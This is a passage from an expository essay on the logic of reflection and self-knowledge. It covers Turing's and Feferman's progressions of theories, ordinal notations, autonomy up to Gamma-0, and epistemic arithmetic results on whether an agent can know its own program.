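3. U therefore proves Con(U).
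4. By Gödel's second theorem, U is inconsistent.
5. This contradicts the axiom Con(U), so θ is true.

PA can carry out steps 1 to 4, and the consistency axiom does the rest.

If θ were false, the second output would put the successor of lim(e) in the sequence leading up to lim(e). A descent from lim(e) could then go to suc(lim(e)), back down to lim(e), and so on forever. The code is therefore a notation only if θ is true, and anyone who asserts that it is one has already assumed θ.

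The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the infinitely many consistency axioms added before stage ω play no part in proving θ, and that a contrived description of PA's own axioms would do just as well. One such description counts a sentence as an axiom if it is an axiom of PA, or if it is 0 = 1 and some number fails the test. If θ is true, this description picks out exactly PA's axioms. But the claim that the axioms so described are consistent implies θ, because if θ were false, 0 = 1 would be among them. A description of this kind can make PA's consistency statement imply any Π1 truth we choose, whereas Feferman's 1960 description made the statement too weak to be informative.

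Turing wrote that the result "as usual is of no value". He gave the example of Fermat's last theorem, which was then unproved. His ordinal logic could prove the theorem if it was true, but the prover would have to accept a certain formula as an ordinal formula (his term for an ordinal notation), and accepting it would in effect mean assuming the theorem.

### Feferman's theorem and the sharper bounds

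Turing wanted his own progression to prove every true Π2 sentence, not just the true Π1 sentences. A Π2 sentence is a claim that for every x there is a y that passes some decidable test, such as "For every request, the program eventually answers." His progression used a form of local reflection. He expected it to be complete for Π2 sentences but couldn't prove that it was.

A progression based on local reflection isn't complete. Every theory in it follows from PA together with all the true Π1 sentences, and these leave some true Π2 sentence unproved. Suppose T_b follows from PA and the true Π1 sentences, and take a new axiom "if T_b proves φ, then φ". If T_b does not prove φ, then "T_b does not prove φ" is a true Π1 sentence, and it implies the axiom. If T_b does prove φ, then φ already follows, and so does the axiom. An agent could therefore iterate local reflection along every correct notation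 and still be unable to prove that a certain program always answers, even though it does.

Feferman (1962), in *Transfinite recursive progressions of axiomatic theories*, used uniform reflection at each step instead. Every true sentence of arithmetic, however complex, is then provable in the theory at some notation in O. If PA is sound, the theories at all notations in O together prove exactly the truths of arithmetic, although a program can list the theorems of each theory.

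Uniform reflection works because it imitates the ω-rule, which lets one infer "every number has the property" from infinitely many premises, one for each number. In 1959, Shoenfield proved that PA becomes complete if one can apply this rule whenever a program generates the proofs of the premises. *Reducing ω-model reflection to iterated syntactic reflection* (2021) describes how Feferman simulated such proofs by iterating uniform reflection along a carefully chosen notation.

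Feferman's original proof is notoriously hard. In *Feferman's completeness theorem*, Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024) give an easier one that makes the role of the notation clear. Their proof replaces notations with computable orders, in which a program decides which of two elements comes first.

1. Given a sentence φ, they construct a computable order L such that ACA₀, the finitely axiomatized extension of PA, proves that φ is true exactly when L is a well-order. If φ is false, some functions supply the counterexamples. The elements of L are finite attempts at such functions that have not yet failed. If φ is true, every attempt fails eventually and L has no infinite descent. If φ is false, a successful attempt goes on forever and produces one.
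2. ACA₀ with the axiom that L is a well-order proves the same arithmetical sentences as PA with induction along L. So PA with this induction proves φ.
3. Iterated uniform reflection along L, with one extra point on top, proves the induction. The theory at a point b proves, for each c below b, that induction holds up to c. Reflecting on that theory turns "provable for each c" into "true for every c", and induction up to b follows. Löb's theorem justifies the argument, because it lets the authors assume that their claim is provable in PA while they prove it.

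Once again, the truth of φ is hidden in whether an order is a well-order.

Feferman's proof gave an upper bound of ω^(ω^(ω+1)) on the ordinals required. Pakhomov and colleagues lower the bound to ω^ω by showing that every true arithmetical sentence is provable along a notation for some ordinal below ω^ω. This is the smallest possible bound because, for each ordinal below ω^ω, some true arithmetical sentence is not provable along any notation for that ordinal.

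They also give bounds that depend on the sentence's complexity. A Πk sentence has k alternating blocks of quantifiers, starting with "every". For a true Π_{2n+1} sentence, a notation for ω^(n+1) + 1 is enough, which gives Turing's ω + 1 when n is 0. If the notation can be replaced by any computable order that PA can verify to be linear, ω^n + 1 is enough. For example, a true Π3 sentence needs at most a notation for ω² + 1, or a computable order of type ω + 1. Orders of type ω^n or shorter are not enough even for all true Π_{2n} sentences.

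The upper bound for computable orders uses a 1990 theorem of Ash and Knight, which turns a Π_{2n+1} sentence into an order that has type ω^n if the sentence is true. If the sentence is false, the order contains copies of ω^n arranged like the rational numbers, with infinite descents among them. The lower bound comes from the complexity of recognising short orders. All the theories built along orders of type ω^n or less follow from one standard iteration plus the true Σ_{2n} sentences, whose quantifiers start with "some". The length of the order therefore limits how complex a truth can be encoded in the choice of order.

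Pakhomov and colleagues call Feferman's theorem essentially a negative result, because the least ordinal at which a sentence becomes provable doesn't measure the sentence's strength. With natural notation systems, however, the length of the iteration does reflect strength. They quote Franzén, who calls the theorem "a dramatic illustration of the role of intensionality in logic", meaning that results depend on how things are described as well as on what they are.

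### Why this gives no usable checklist

If two agents each report that they started from PA and took ω+1 reflection steps, we still don't know what either of them accepts. One may have used the ordinary notation for ω, and the other a notation built around Fermat's last theorem. If PA is sound and both notations are correct, the agents will never contradict each other, but one may have proofs that the other lacks.

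Turing showed that, under almost any reasonable notation, completeness is incompatible with invariance, his term for the property that equal ordinals give equal theorems. Demanding invariance to remove the ambiguity would therefore sacrifice completeness. Suppose a sentence B first becomes provable at some infinite ordinal. Turing constructed, from any Π2 sentence A, an expression that represents this ordinal if A is true and a smaller one if A is false. Under invariance, B would be provable along the expression exactly when A is true. A program could then list all the Π2 truths by searching for proofs of B along these expressions, but no program can list them all.

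A program also cannot pick out the correct notations. If it could, it could list them all. Turing's method combines any such list into a notation for an ordinal larger than every ordinal the list represents, so this notation would be missing from the list. The same argument rules out a program that recognises a smaller collection with at least one notation for every ordinal that has one.

Even a non-mechanical choice has problems. A path through O selects one notation for each ordinal that has any, and each selection extends the earlier ones. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) reports Feferman's result that uniform reflection along some paths proves every arithmetical truth. But no such path is definable even by a Σ¹₁ formula, which can state that some infinite set of numbers has an arithmetical property. *Re: Progressions of theories*, a post to the Foundations of Mathematics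 mailing list, contrasts the completeness theorems, which depend on "convoluted non-standard definitions of the axioms", with Feferman and Spector's proof that some definable paths are incomplete. Their result doesn't depend on how the theories are described.

A wrong notation does more harm than a missing one, because it can make the agent's theory inconsistent. Turing's construction does this when θ is false. An untrusted suggester that wants an agent to accept a false θ can supply suc(lim(e)) and present it as an ordinary reflection step past ω. A proof checker will accept the proof of θ, since it is valid in the new theory. But that theory also proves every other sentence, including that any successor is safe. To protect itself, the agent must check the notation, and for a notation built this way, that is at least as hard as checking θ.

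Turing hoped to confine the non-mechanical steps in mathematics to judgments that particular formulae represent ordinals, and to leave the rest to machines. This division is still useful to an outsider because it shows exactly which steps must be taken on trust. But when someone builds the notation for an ordinal from the sentence they want to prove, the judgment that it represents an ordinal is as open to doubt as the sentence itself. Welch, in *Some Reflections on Alan Turing's Centenary*, calls the results of Turing's paper equivocal and perhaps somewhat disappointing to Turing.

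### The agent is one program

One objection to this view is that an actual self-modifying agent runs on code. It can rewrite that code, but one fixed program can simulate the first version and every later one. Any method the agent uses to choose its notations is also a computation. So the sentences it ever accepts, running by itself, form a computably enumerable set, and by Craig's trick that set has decidable axioms. On this objection, the agent's source code is the finite list of its commitments.

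This is right as a claim about what the agent will output. It also implies that a consistent agent that endorses any list it recognises as its own must at some point fail to take a reflection step that its standards recommend. For example, suppose every notation the agent will ever use is correct. Turing's construction combines them into another correct notation that the agent never uses. If the agent could see that its own list was correct, it would have every reason to use the new notation too.

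Defenders of inexhaustibility can reply that a commitment set contains what the agent *would* endorse on ideal reflection, rather than a record of its outputs. On this view, the source code doesn't determine how much idealisation that allows.

Suppose first that we idealise only time and memory. The objection still holds, because the commitment set is then whatever the program would eventually print, including any mistakes. If a bug would make the agent accept a bad notation after a trillion steps, the agent is committed to every sentence.

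We could instead idealise away the agent's mistakes and define its commitments by its standard, which may be to reflect along all correct notations and no others, even though its code contains only an imperfect test for them. If each step is uniform reflection, Feferman's theorem implies that any agent with this standard whose base theory is sound and contains PA is committed to exactly the truths of arithmetic, which no program can list. All such agents have the same arithmetical commitments, so we can't learn anything about a particular agent from them. It is also hard to call the result the agent's own reflection when something outside the agent has to supply the correct notations.

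A designer could build such a dependence into a finite program that accepts any notation an outside source certifies. The code would then fix how the agent responds to the source, but not which sentences it accepts. The agent would reach every arithmetical truth if the source were perfect, but a careless source would lead it to a contradiction. Turing considered an "oracle" that recognises ordinal formulae, and found that no uniform process consulting it could solve certain classes of problems beyond arithmetic.

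The reply therefore works only if ideal reflection includes help that the agent's own computation can't provide. Without that help, the agent needs a rule for which notations it may use, and the obvious one is to iterate only along ordinals that it has already justified.

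## The view that one finite rule generates the commitments

Such a rule must exclude notations that hide an unproved sentence, and the agent must be able to apply it unaided. Georg Kreisel proposed one in 1958. Under his autonomy condition, the agent may iterate reflection along an ordering only after proving, at a stage it has already reached, that the ordering is well founded. Strahm (2016), in *Unfolding schematic systems*, calls this the crucial condition that Turing's and Feferman's earlier progressions lacked.

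Suppose the agent begins with a theory of numbers and sets, S₀, such as ACA₀. Let I(a) be the sentence that the notation a gives a well-founded ordering. In S₀, this is the claim that any set contains the whole ordering if it contains every point whose predecessors are all in the set. Once S₀ proves I(a), the agent may use S_a, the theory that iterates uniform reflection along a. If S_a proves I(b) for some longer ordering b, the agent may use S_b. It can repeat this any finite number of times.

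The condition blocks the trick behind Turing's completeness theorem. S₀ can prove that if Turing's notation for ω+1 is correct, then the sentence θ is true, so any proof that the ordering is well founded also yields a proof of θ. An untrusted suggester could therefore get the agent to accept a false θ only by proving θ in a theory the agent already uses.

The process is also mechanical and needs no outside certification. A program can list the theorems of S₀, start listing the theorems of S_a whenever it finds a proof of I(a), and treat each new theory in the same way.

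### How far justified reflection goes

The limit of this process is an ordinal called Γ₀, which Solomon Feferman and Kurt Schütte found independently in the early 1960s. Its definition uses a family of functions named after Oswald Veblen:

- φ(0, β) is ω^β.
- Some ordinals satisfy ω^β = β. The smallest is ε₀, the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. The function φ(1, β) lists these fixed points in order, so φ(1, 0) = ε₀.
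- φ(2, β) lists the fixed points of φ(1, β). In general, φ(α, β) lists the ordinals that are fixed points of every earlier function in the family.

Starting with 1 and repeatedly replacing α with φ(α, 0) gives the sequence 1, ε₀, φ(ε₀, 0), φ(φ(ε₀, 0), 0) and so on. Γ₀ is the first ordinal greater than every term in this sequence. It is also the first ordinal α for which φ(α, 0) = α.

The autonomous agent proceeds in the same way. Once it has justified an ordering of length α, it can reflect along that ordering and prove that sets exist at α successive levels of definition. It then uses those sets to prove that an ordering of length φ(α, 0) is well founded. The agent can justify every ordinal below Γ₀ in finitely many steps, but Feferman proved that no finite number of steps justifies Γ₀ itself.

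Feferman and Schütte took Γ₀ to be the limit of predicative reasoning. A definition is impredicative if it picks out a set by referring to a totality that includes that set. A predicativist accepts the natural numbers but rejects impredicative definitions, and can build sets in levels. The lowest level contains the sets definable in arithmetic, and each later level contains those definable by quantifying over sets already built. The theory of these levels is called ramified analysis. To continue up to level α, the predicativist must first prove that α is a well-ordering, using only sets from earlier levels. This is the autonomy condition again, and it also gives Γ₀ as the limit.

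In an early paper, Feferman himself strongly believed that his account was correct but was not convinced that the results up to then were conclusive. Simpson (1998) quotes the paper in *Predicativity*, a set of slides for a symposium on Feferman's work.

### A closure that does not mention ordinals

Strahm objects to the autonomous progressions because an agent that accepts PA is not obviously committed to any theory of orderings. In *Reflecting on incompleteness*, Feferman (1991) looked for "a more realistic and perspicuous finite generation procedure". His answer, the reflective closure, adds a truth predicate that applies even to sentences containing the word "true".

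The predicate follows Saul Kripke's idea that sentences acquire truth values in stages, starting from plain facts, and that some never acquire one. Write T(s) for "s is true" and F(s) for "s is false", which means that the negation of s is true. Cantini (2023), in *Reflecting and unfolding*, lists the axioms that Feferman adds to PA:

1. An equation is true if its two sides have the same value, and false if they differ.
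2. "s is true" is true exactly when s is true, and false exactly when s is false.
3. "s is false" is true exactly when s is false, and false exactly when s is true.
4. "Not A" is true exactly when A is false, and false exactly when A is true.
5. "A and B" is true exactly when both are true, and false exactly when at least one is false.
6. "For every x, A(x)" is true exactly when A(n) is true for every number n, and false exactly when A(n) is false for some n.

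The theory KF, named for Kripke and Feferman, has no axiom requiring every sentence to be true or false. The liar sentence, which is equivalent to its own untruth, can therefore be neither.

The strength of KF depends on how far the agent extends induction. Cantini reports that KF is no stronger than PA if induction covers only formulas without T. If induction covers all formulas, KF is as strong as ramified analysis below ε₀. The ordinal ε₀ appears because ordinary induction on numbers yields transfinite induction up to each ordinal below it. KF can apply that induction to claims about truth, so for any α below ε₀ it can prove that sentences with truth nested α levels deep have definite truth values.

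A stronger version, the schematic reflective closure, replaces the infinitely many induction axioms of PA with a single one:

P(0) ∧ ∀n (P(n) → P(n+1)) → ∀n P(n).

Here P stands for any predicate the agent comes to understand, including predicates it doesn't have words for yet. Once the agent has proved a statement in the language of arithmetic plus P, a substitution rule lets it replace P throughout with any formula, even one that contains T.

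This rule takes the agent from ε₀ to Γ₀. Suppose the agent has proved transfinite induction up to α for P. It can then substitute formulas about truth for P, which lets it work with α levels of truth. With these levels it can prove induction for P up to φ(α, 0), and then substitute again. Each round has the same effect as one move in the autonomous progression, although the rule's statement includes no ordering. Feferman proved that the schematic closure of PA has exactly the strength of ramified analysis below Γ₀.

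### Deriving Con(PA) by substitution

An agent that starts with PA can use the schematic closure to derive Con(PA). A sentence is arithmetical if it contains neither P nor T.

1. In the induction axiom, replace P(n) with "every arithmetical sentence with at most n logical symbols is either true or false, and not both". The truth axioms give the case for 0 and the step from n to n+1. So every arithmetical sentence is exactly one of true and false.
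2. Let A be any arithmetical formula, and replace P(n) with "A(n) is true". By step 1 and the truth axioms, the result amounts to the claim that PA's induction axiom for A is true. The remaining axioms of PA are true by direct checking.
3. Replace P(n) with "every sentence that has a PA-proof of at most n lines is true". The axioms are true by step 2. If A and "if A then B" are both true, then A is not false, so B must be true. The other rules of logic preserve truth too. So everything PA proves is true.
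4. By the axiom for equations, 0 = 1 is not true. So PA does not prove 0 = 1, which is Con(PA).

Step 3 establishes global reflection for PA. The agent derives it, rather than adopting it as an axiom, by accepting the truth axioms and treating induction as valid for any meaningful predicate, including truth.

Those are still additions to PA, and an agent that accepts PA might reject either one. Cantini asks why an agent that has introduced truth as a resource should also have to extend induction to it. Everything the derivation proves beyond PA depends on that extension.

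### Unfolding

Strahm reports that Feferman came to think the truth axioms had an "air of artificiality". It is at least questionable whether they are as evident as the axioms of PA, and stating them requires a good deal of machinery for coding sentences as numbers. Feferman's later proposal, unfolding, starts from a different question. In *Unfolding finitist arithmetic*, Feferman and Strahm (2010) ask which operations and predicates, and which principles about them, someone who has accepted a system S ought to accept.

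The main example starts with less than PA: zero, successor, predecessor and the induction axiom for P, with no addition or multiplication. The unfolding adds operations, which behave like programs and can take other programs as inputs. The agent can write a program for addition that calls itself, but must still prove that the program always halts. It does this by replacing P(n) in the induction axiom with "the program halts on inputs m and n". Multiplication follows in the same way, and a further substitution gives all of PA's induction axioms.

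The full unfolding also treats predicates as objects. The agent can negate them, combine them and quantify over numbers in them. An axiom called Join lets it merge an infinite sequence of predicates into one, provided some operation generates the sequence. Join allows the agent to pass from the finite levels of ramified analysis to the transfinite ones.

| System | Strength |
|---|---|
| Reflective closure of PA, old induction only | PA |
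| Reflective closure of PA, induction for all formulas | Ramified analysis below ε₀ |
| Schematic reflective closure of PA | Ramified analysis below Γ₀ |
| Unfolding with operations only | PA |
| Unfolding with predicates but without Join | Ramified analysis at finite levels |
| Full unfolding | Ramified analysis below Γ₀ |

*The unfolding of non-finitist arithmetic* (2000) established the three unfolding results. The systems that agree at Γ₀ reach it by essentially the same well-ordering proof, and logicians designed the later ones when they already regarded Γ₀ as the right answer. Their agreement is therefore not independent confirmation that reflection on arithmetic ends there.

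The result of unfolding depends on the agent's base theory, unlike the result of iteration along every correct notation. In finitist arithmetic, the agent's statements cannot use "for every number" as a logical operation. Strahm reports that the full unfolding of this system is no stronger than primitive recursive arithmetic, which is much weaker than PA. If the agent also accepts a rule for passing from well-founded orderings to induction along them, the unfolding has exactly the strength of PA.

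### What an outsider can check and the agent cannot endorse

If an agent claims to be committed to some sentence, an outsider can ask for a derivation in the schematic closure. A program can then check each line, including each use of the substitution rule, so the outsider doesn't have to judge whether a strange notation is correct. Two agents that start from PA and apply the same rule also have the same commitments.

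As with PA, the outsider can't always refute a false claim that the agent is committed to something, and checking derivations doesn't show that the rule is sound. To prove the whole system consistent, the outsider needs something like induction along an ordering of length Γ₀.

Let R be everything the rule generates from PA. A program can list R, so the earlier conflict between listing, recognition and endorsement applies here too. If R is consistent, an agent that recognises R as the complete list of its commitments and endorses it also accepts Con(R), the statement that R is consistent. The rule does not generate Con(R), so R leaves out one of the agent's commitments.

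Koskensilta (2004), in *Proof "from the book"*, a post to the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list, considers the attractive general policy of accepting any method of extending theories that the starting theory proves safe. The policy fails for the same reason. The extended theory would prove that the starting theory is consistent and that the extension preserved consistency, so it would prove its own consistency.

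The agent can still endorse everything it has reached. In the autonomous progression, the next stage proves the soundness of S_a, and a later stage proves the soundness of that stage, but no stage proves the soundness of all the stages together.

### Weaver's objection to stopping at Γ₀

In *Predicativity beyond Γ0*, Weaver argues that no coherent position accepts every ordinal below Γ₀ but not Γ₀ itself. Let γ₀ be 1 and let γₙ₊₁ be φ(γₙ, 0), so that Γ₀ is the limit of the sequence. The agent can justify each γₙ by the same argument. An agent that accepts induction on the natural numbers ought to notice this and conclude that all of them are justified.

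The autonomous agent can't draw this conclusion, because its reflection step is a rule that lets it infer A once it has proved I(a) and found a proof of A in S_a. Weaver compares this rule with the general principle that, for every a, if I(a) holds and S_a proves A, then A. The agent can use the principle inside an argument before it has proved I(a). Let aₙ be a standard notation for γₙ.

1. Assume I(aₙ).
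2. The theory at aₙ proves I(aₙ₊₁), by a proof that has the same form for every n.
3. By the general principle, I(aₙ₊₁).
4. By induction on n, I(aₙ) holds for every n.
5. Any descent from Γ₀ immediately drops below some γₙ, so the ordering of length Γ₀ is well founded too.

Kreisel gave several reasons why an agent that accepts every instance of the rule would reject the principle. He claimed, for one, that the principle involves the concept of predicative proof and that this concept has no place in predicative mathematics. Weaver replies that each instance of the rule involves this concept just as much.

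Kreisel also seems to have argued that the agent cannot survey the whole series of proofs, because the later ones use sets it hasn't built yet. (Weaver finds the passage obscure and offers this as the best reading.) But a predicativist has to survey a similar series even to get past the finite levels of ramified analysis. Each finite level comes from the one before, and accepting all of them together requires an induction about levels not yet built. This reply seems right, and it is hard to see how Kreisel's argument could exclude Γ₀ without also excluding level ω.

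In his last attempt, Kreisel suggested that the agent might extract the soundness of S_a from the details of its proof of I(a). Weaver answers that anyone who worked out such a method could presumably formalise it. The agent could then reflect once on the formalised method and obtain the general principle.

Defenders of Γ₀ can reply that only an outsider can see the boundary, because the agent sees only the stages it has reached, not the whole sequence of γₙ and its limit. Koskensilta holds that predicativists can recognise that adding uniform reflection to a correct theory gives a correct theory, and that iterating it does too. But they can't recognise as correct the step to accepting everything that autonomous iteration will ever prove.

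Gödel's theorem doesn't establish this reply, because it shows only that an agent whose commitments are exactly R cannot endorse R. Weaver disputes that the agent's commitments are exactly R. In *Is set theory indispensable?* (2009), he argues that a predicativist who saw that he would accept each instance would thereby grasp the validity of the whole construction and go beyond Γ₀.

One could build an agent that stops, with code that contains the rule but not the principle. If the rule is sound, the agent would never contradict itself or justify Γ₀. But the agent can read its code. If it trusts the rule it finds there, it has a reason to adopt the principle, and if it doesn't, it has no good reason to keep using the rule. The rule is therefore more convincing as a description of a stable program than as a description of a stable result of reflection.

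Weaver has another objection, which would lower the limit of these systems. The agent's proof of I(a) is about *sets*. To conclude that S_a is sound, the agent would need transfinite induction for the property "S_b is sound", which the language of S₀ cannot express. In classical mathematics an axiom can turn such a property into a set, but the axiom is impredicative. Weaver's *Predicative well-ordering* (2018) describes the resulting predicativist as someone who can "magically intuit" the step in each case without recognising a general ability to make it. If he is right, the permission to reflect along a justified ordering is a further assumption, and accepting arithmetic does not commit the agent to it.

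The schematic closure has the corresponding problem with its placeholder P. One of its axioms states that the sentence "P(n)" is true exactly when P(n) holds. If the agent could substitute for P in that axiom, replacing P with "x = x" would make the sentence "P(0)" true, and replacing P with "x ≠ x" would make the same sentence untrue, because substitution does not change the code number of "P(0)". Feferman's rule prevents this contradiction by allowing substitution only into statements without T. The agent can still use the axiom to prove such a statement and then substitute into the result.

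Weaver objects that no single reading of P supports both the truth axiom, which makes sense if P stands for a fixed set, and the substitution rule, which makes sense if P stands for anything at all. Feferman had seen this difficulty and called it the weakest point in the case for the closure's fundamental significance. Weaver's criticism of unfolding is partly out of date. He objected most strongly to an operator that produces *least* fixed points, which he considered plainly impredicative, and the version Strahm presents does not require the fixed points to be least. But that version keeps a placeholder P with a similar restriction on substitution.

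Weaver argues that predicative methods reach far beyond Γ₀, to the small Veblen ordinal and probably further. He proposes no new boundary and doesn't expect anyone to formalise exactly how far they go. His *Hierarchies of Tarskian truth predicates* (2022) describes a hierarchy of truth theories over PA that reaches every ordinal below Γ₀ and passes Γ₀ with one further step. His position is close to the view that no finite list is complete. The dispute about predicativity continues, and Avron's *Poincaré-Weyl's predicativity* (2024) also goes beyond Γ₀.

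### Taking the closure of the closure

If an agent ought to accept the reflective closure of PA, it seemingly ought to accept the reflective closure of the resulting theory too. Jeffrey Ketland wrote on the same mailing list that he could not see why Feferman didn't advocate this.

According to Weaver, Feferman's reason was that iteration would undermine the idea of a partial truth predicate. Truth in the closure is supposed to be an unfinished process in which some sentences never receive a truth value. Adding a second truth predicate would mean treating the results of the first as a completed whole.

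In a related reply earlier in the exchange, Koskensilta argues that the second closure is generally stronger than anything the agent gets by autonomously iterating reflection, because it introduces a Kripke-style hierarchy of truth predicates. An agent might have good reasons to accept such a hierarchy, but they would be reasons about the nature of truth, and it is implausible that anyone who accepts PA has already accepted them.

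Ketland objected that adding even a single ordinary truth predicate lets one prove new arithmetical theorems once induction covers formulas containing it, so the charge of adding substantial assumptions applies to the first step as well. Koskensilta answered by distinguishing what is implicit in a theory from what is implicit in *accepting* it. One needs to know very little about truth to see that one should accept a reflection principle for a theory one accepts as true, but one needs to know more to iterate Kripke's construction. The distinction is reasonable, but it also counts against the 1991 closure, because KF already contains one round of that construction.

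A technical obstacle also arises if the agent iterates in the simplest way, by adding "everything KF proves is true" to KF and keeping the same truth predicate. Brocci and Leigh (2026), in *Minimising disquotational truth*, report that KF fails this test of trustworthiness. KF uses classical logic, so it proves "the liar sentence holds or it doesn't". The added principle makes this disjunction true, and the truth axioms then make the liar either true or false. But by the same axioms the liar is true exactly when it is false, so it is both. Versions of KF with an axiom that no sentence is both true and false become inconsistent.

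The agent can still trust KF in other ways. It can add Con(KF), or a new truth predicate for the old language, without contradiction, because Kripke's construction supplies an interpretation of "true" under which all the axioms hold. Weaver's preferred addition also avoids the problem. He would add only that every sentence the closure proves *to be true* is true, and the closure does not prove that the disjunction about the liar is true. Brocci and Leigh also describe a truth theory in a non-classical logic that passes the test. It proves no new arithmetic by itself, so its defenders add iterated reflection, and the result again closes at Γ₀.

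Koskensilta accepts that if the closure of a theory is acceptable, then so is the closure of the closure. He argues only that we can't learn from the later closures what was implicit in accepting the original theory. That matters to someone studying PA, but it gives a self-modifying agent little reason to stop at the first closure. Once the agent adopts that closure, it accepts a stronger theory than PA, and its commitment set includes whatever it should accept next by its own standards. If the standard is "accept the closure of what you accept", the agent should take the closure again. A standard that applied only to PA would single out the agent's first theory, and it isn't clear why the agent should still care which theory came first.

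An agent that continues needs to decide how long to iterate the closure. It can use the autonomy condition again and iterate only along orderings that an earlier stage has justified. This is another finite rule with a larger output, and the agent can't endorse that output as a whole either.

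## The view that the agent is a finite program but cannot know which one

An agent that runs on code without outside help accepts only what one fixed program will eventually print, however often it takes the closure. So a finite list of its commitments exists. On a third view, the agent cannot both identify this list as its own and know that everything on it is true.

Kurt Gödel described this possibility in a 1951 lecture about the human mind. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, restates the lecture using three sets of sentences. F contains what some formal system proves or, equivalently, what some program prints. K contains everything an idealised mind could prove by any means, and T contains the truths. Koellner assumes that K contains only truths. As with PA, if everything in F is true, F does not contain Con(F), so a mind that can prove F sound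 can prove a sentence that is not in F. Gödel also concluded that either no F equals K, or there is a truth that the mind can neither prove nor refute.

This conclusion is called Gödel's disjunction. To prove it, suppose some F is the same as K. Then everything in F is true, so F leaves out some truth s. F also leaves out the negation of s, because that negation is false. Since K is the same set, the mind can neither prove nor refute s.

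Gödel believed that the mind is not a machine, but claimed to have established only the disjunction. He allowed that a finite rule might produce everything the mind can prove, in which case we "could certainly never know it to be such". We would then mistake our inability to understand our own workings for inexhaustibility.

### The step missing from Lucas and Penrose

J. R. Lucas in 1961 and Roger Penrose in 1989 argued from Gödel's theorem that no machine can match the mind. Given any consistent machine that can do simple arithmetic, they claimed, we can see that its Gödel sentence is true, although the machine can't prove it.

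We can see that a machine's Gödel sentence is true only if we know that the machine is consistent. Gödel's theorem gives us the conditional "if this machine is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true", but the machine can prove that too. Koellner shows how hard it can be to know that a machine is consistent, using one that lists the consequences of PA together with the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem that can be stated as a Π1 sentence. PA refutes every false Π1 sentence, so if PA is sound, this machine is consistent exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true. Someone who could tell whether any given machine is consistent could therefore settle every Π1 sentence. No program can do that, so an argument that starts by granting the mind this ability assumes its conclusion.

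Cheng (2019), in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument*, discusses Stanisław Krajewski's result that a mechanical version of Lucas's strategy produces inconsistent outputs. Suppose a program takes other programs as inputs and, for each one that lists a consistent theory, outputs a sentence missing from that theory. Some program k lists all of these outputs. If they were consistent, the first program, given k, would have to output a sentence that k does not list. But k lists every output, so the outputs are jointly inconsistent. An agent that runs such a program and asserts all its outputs will therefore contradict itself.

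### Benacerraf's conclusion

Benacerraf (2003), in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, a reprint of a 1967 paper, reconstructs Lucas's argument to find out what it really refutes. Let S be everything that follows logically from what I can prove, and suppose that for some program W:

- (a) I can prove that W's output includes basic arithmetic;
- (b) I can prove that S includes everything W prints;
- (c) W prints everything in S.

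Whatever I can prove is true, so S is consistent. Since I have just proved this, (b) lets me prove that W's output is consistent too. Using (a) and W's code, I can express this as the arithmetical sentence Con(W). By (c), W prints Con(W), so by Gödel's second theorem W's output is inconsistent. S includes that output, so S is also inconsistent, which contradicts the first step.

Lucas would reject (c), but the argument shows only that (a), (b) and (c) can't all be true. Benacerraf concludes that I may well be a Turing machine, but one whose program is so complex that I can't find out which machine I am. I can still prove that "whatever I can prove" is consistent, as long as I can't convert that into a statement about a particular program. Listing, recognition and endorsement conflict, and Benacerraf gives up recognition. Even if someone shows me an unlabelled copy of my own code, I can't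 prove both (a) and (b) about it.

In an appendix, Benacerraf points out a problem with his own reconstruction, which relies on the principle that whatever I can prove is true. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence equivalent to "I cannot prove this sentence". If I could prove it, it would be true, so I couldn't prove it. So I can't prove it, which makes it true, and I have now proved it. This contradiction doesn't depend on any assumption about machines.

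### Epistemic arithmetic

Logicians avoid this paradox by treating K as an operator. It attaches to a sentence directly, as "not" does, whereas the diagonal lemma needs a formula about code numbers. Epistemic arithmetic (EA) adds this operator to PA, allows induction for formulas that contain it, and has four further axioms:

- K1: Kφ, whenever φ is a truth of logic.
- K2: if K(φ → ψ) and Kφ, then Kψ.
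- K3: if Kφ, then φ.
- K4: if Kφ, then KKφ.

EA also includes each of its axioms with K in front, so the agent knows arithmetic and K1 to K4. Because it knows K3, the agent knows that its own knowledge is true, a property logicians call factivity. William Reinhardt proved Gödel's disjunction in EA_T, a larger system that adds a truth predicate for EA's language.

Reinhardt also distinguished three versions of the claim that the agent is a machine. The weak thesis is that some program lists exactly what the agent knows. The strong thesis is that the agent *knows* that such a program exists. The super strong thesis is that, for some particular program e, the agent knows that e lists exactly what the agent knows.

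The super strong thesis contradicts EA_T. If the agent knows that Kφ holds exactly when e prints φ, it can replace the operator K with a formula about code numbers. The diagonal lemma then gives a sentence N equivalent to "e does not print N", and the paradox returns.

1. Suppose the agent knows N. By K3, N is true, so e does not print N. But e prints everything the agent knows. So the agent does not know N.
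2. It follows that e does not print N, which makes N true.
3. The agent knows every premise used in lines 1 and 2, so it can repeat the argument and come to know N. This contradicts line 1.

Line 3 requires the agent to know K3. It would not be enough for K3 to be true.

Reinhardt showed that the weak thesis is consistent with EA_T and conjectured the same for the strong thesis. Timothy Carlson proved the conjecture in 2000 with a difficult construction that uses theorems about the structure of the ordinals. An agent can thus consistently know that its knowledge is true and that some program lists that knowledge, provided it does not know which program.

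In *A machine that knows its own code*, Alexander (2013) makes the opposite choice. For each number n, he writes down a set of axioms containing K1, K2, K4, arithmetic, and the statement that program n lists exactly what the agent knows. The set also includes each of these axioms with K in front. A program can list the consequences of this set, and one can compute that program's code from n. By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is an n for which program n itself lists the consequences of the nth set. Alexander then interprets "the agent knows φ" as "φ follows from the nth set". Under this interpretation all the axioms are true, so everything the agent knows is true and K3 holds. But K3 is not among the axioms, and the agent does not know it. The agent therefore cannot infer N, even though it knows that N is true exactly when it does not know N.

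| Result | Axioms | What the agent knows about its program | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinhardt, weak thesis: consistent | EA_T; some program lists the agent's knowledge | Possibly nothing | Any guarantee of knowing that it is a machine |
| Carlson, strong thesis: consistent | EA_T; the agent knows that some program lists its knowledge | That it has one | Knowing which one |
| Reinhardt, super strong thesis: inconsistent | EA_T; the agent knows that program e lists its knowledge | Exactly which one | Nothing, hence the contradiction |
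| Alexander: consistent | EA without knowledge of K3; the agent knows that program e lists its knowledge | Exactly which one | Knowing that its knowledge is true |

### Two candidate programs

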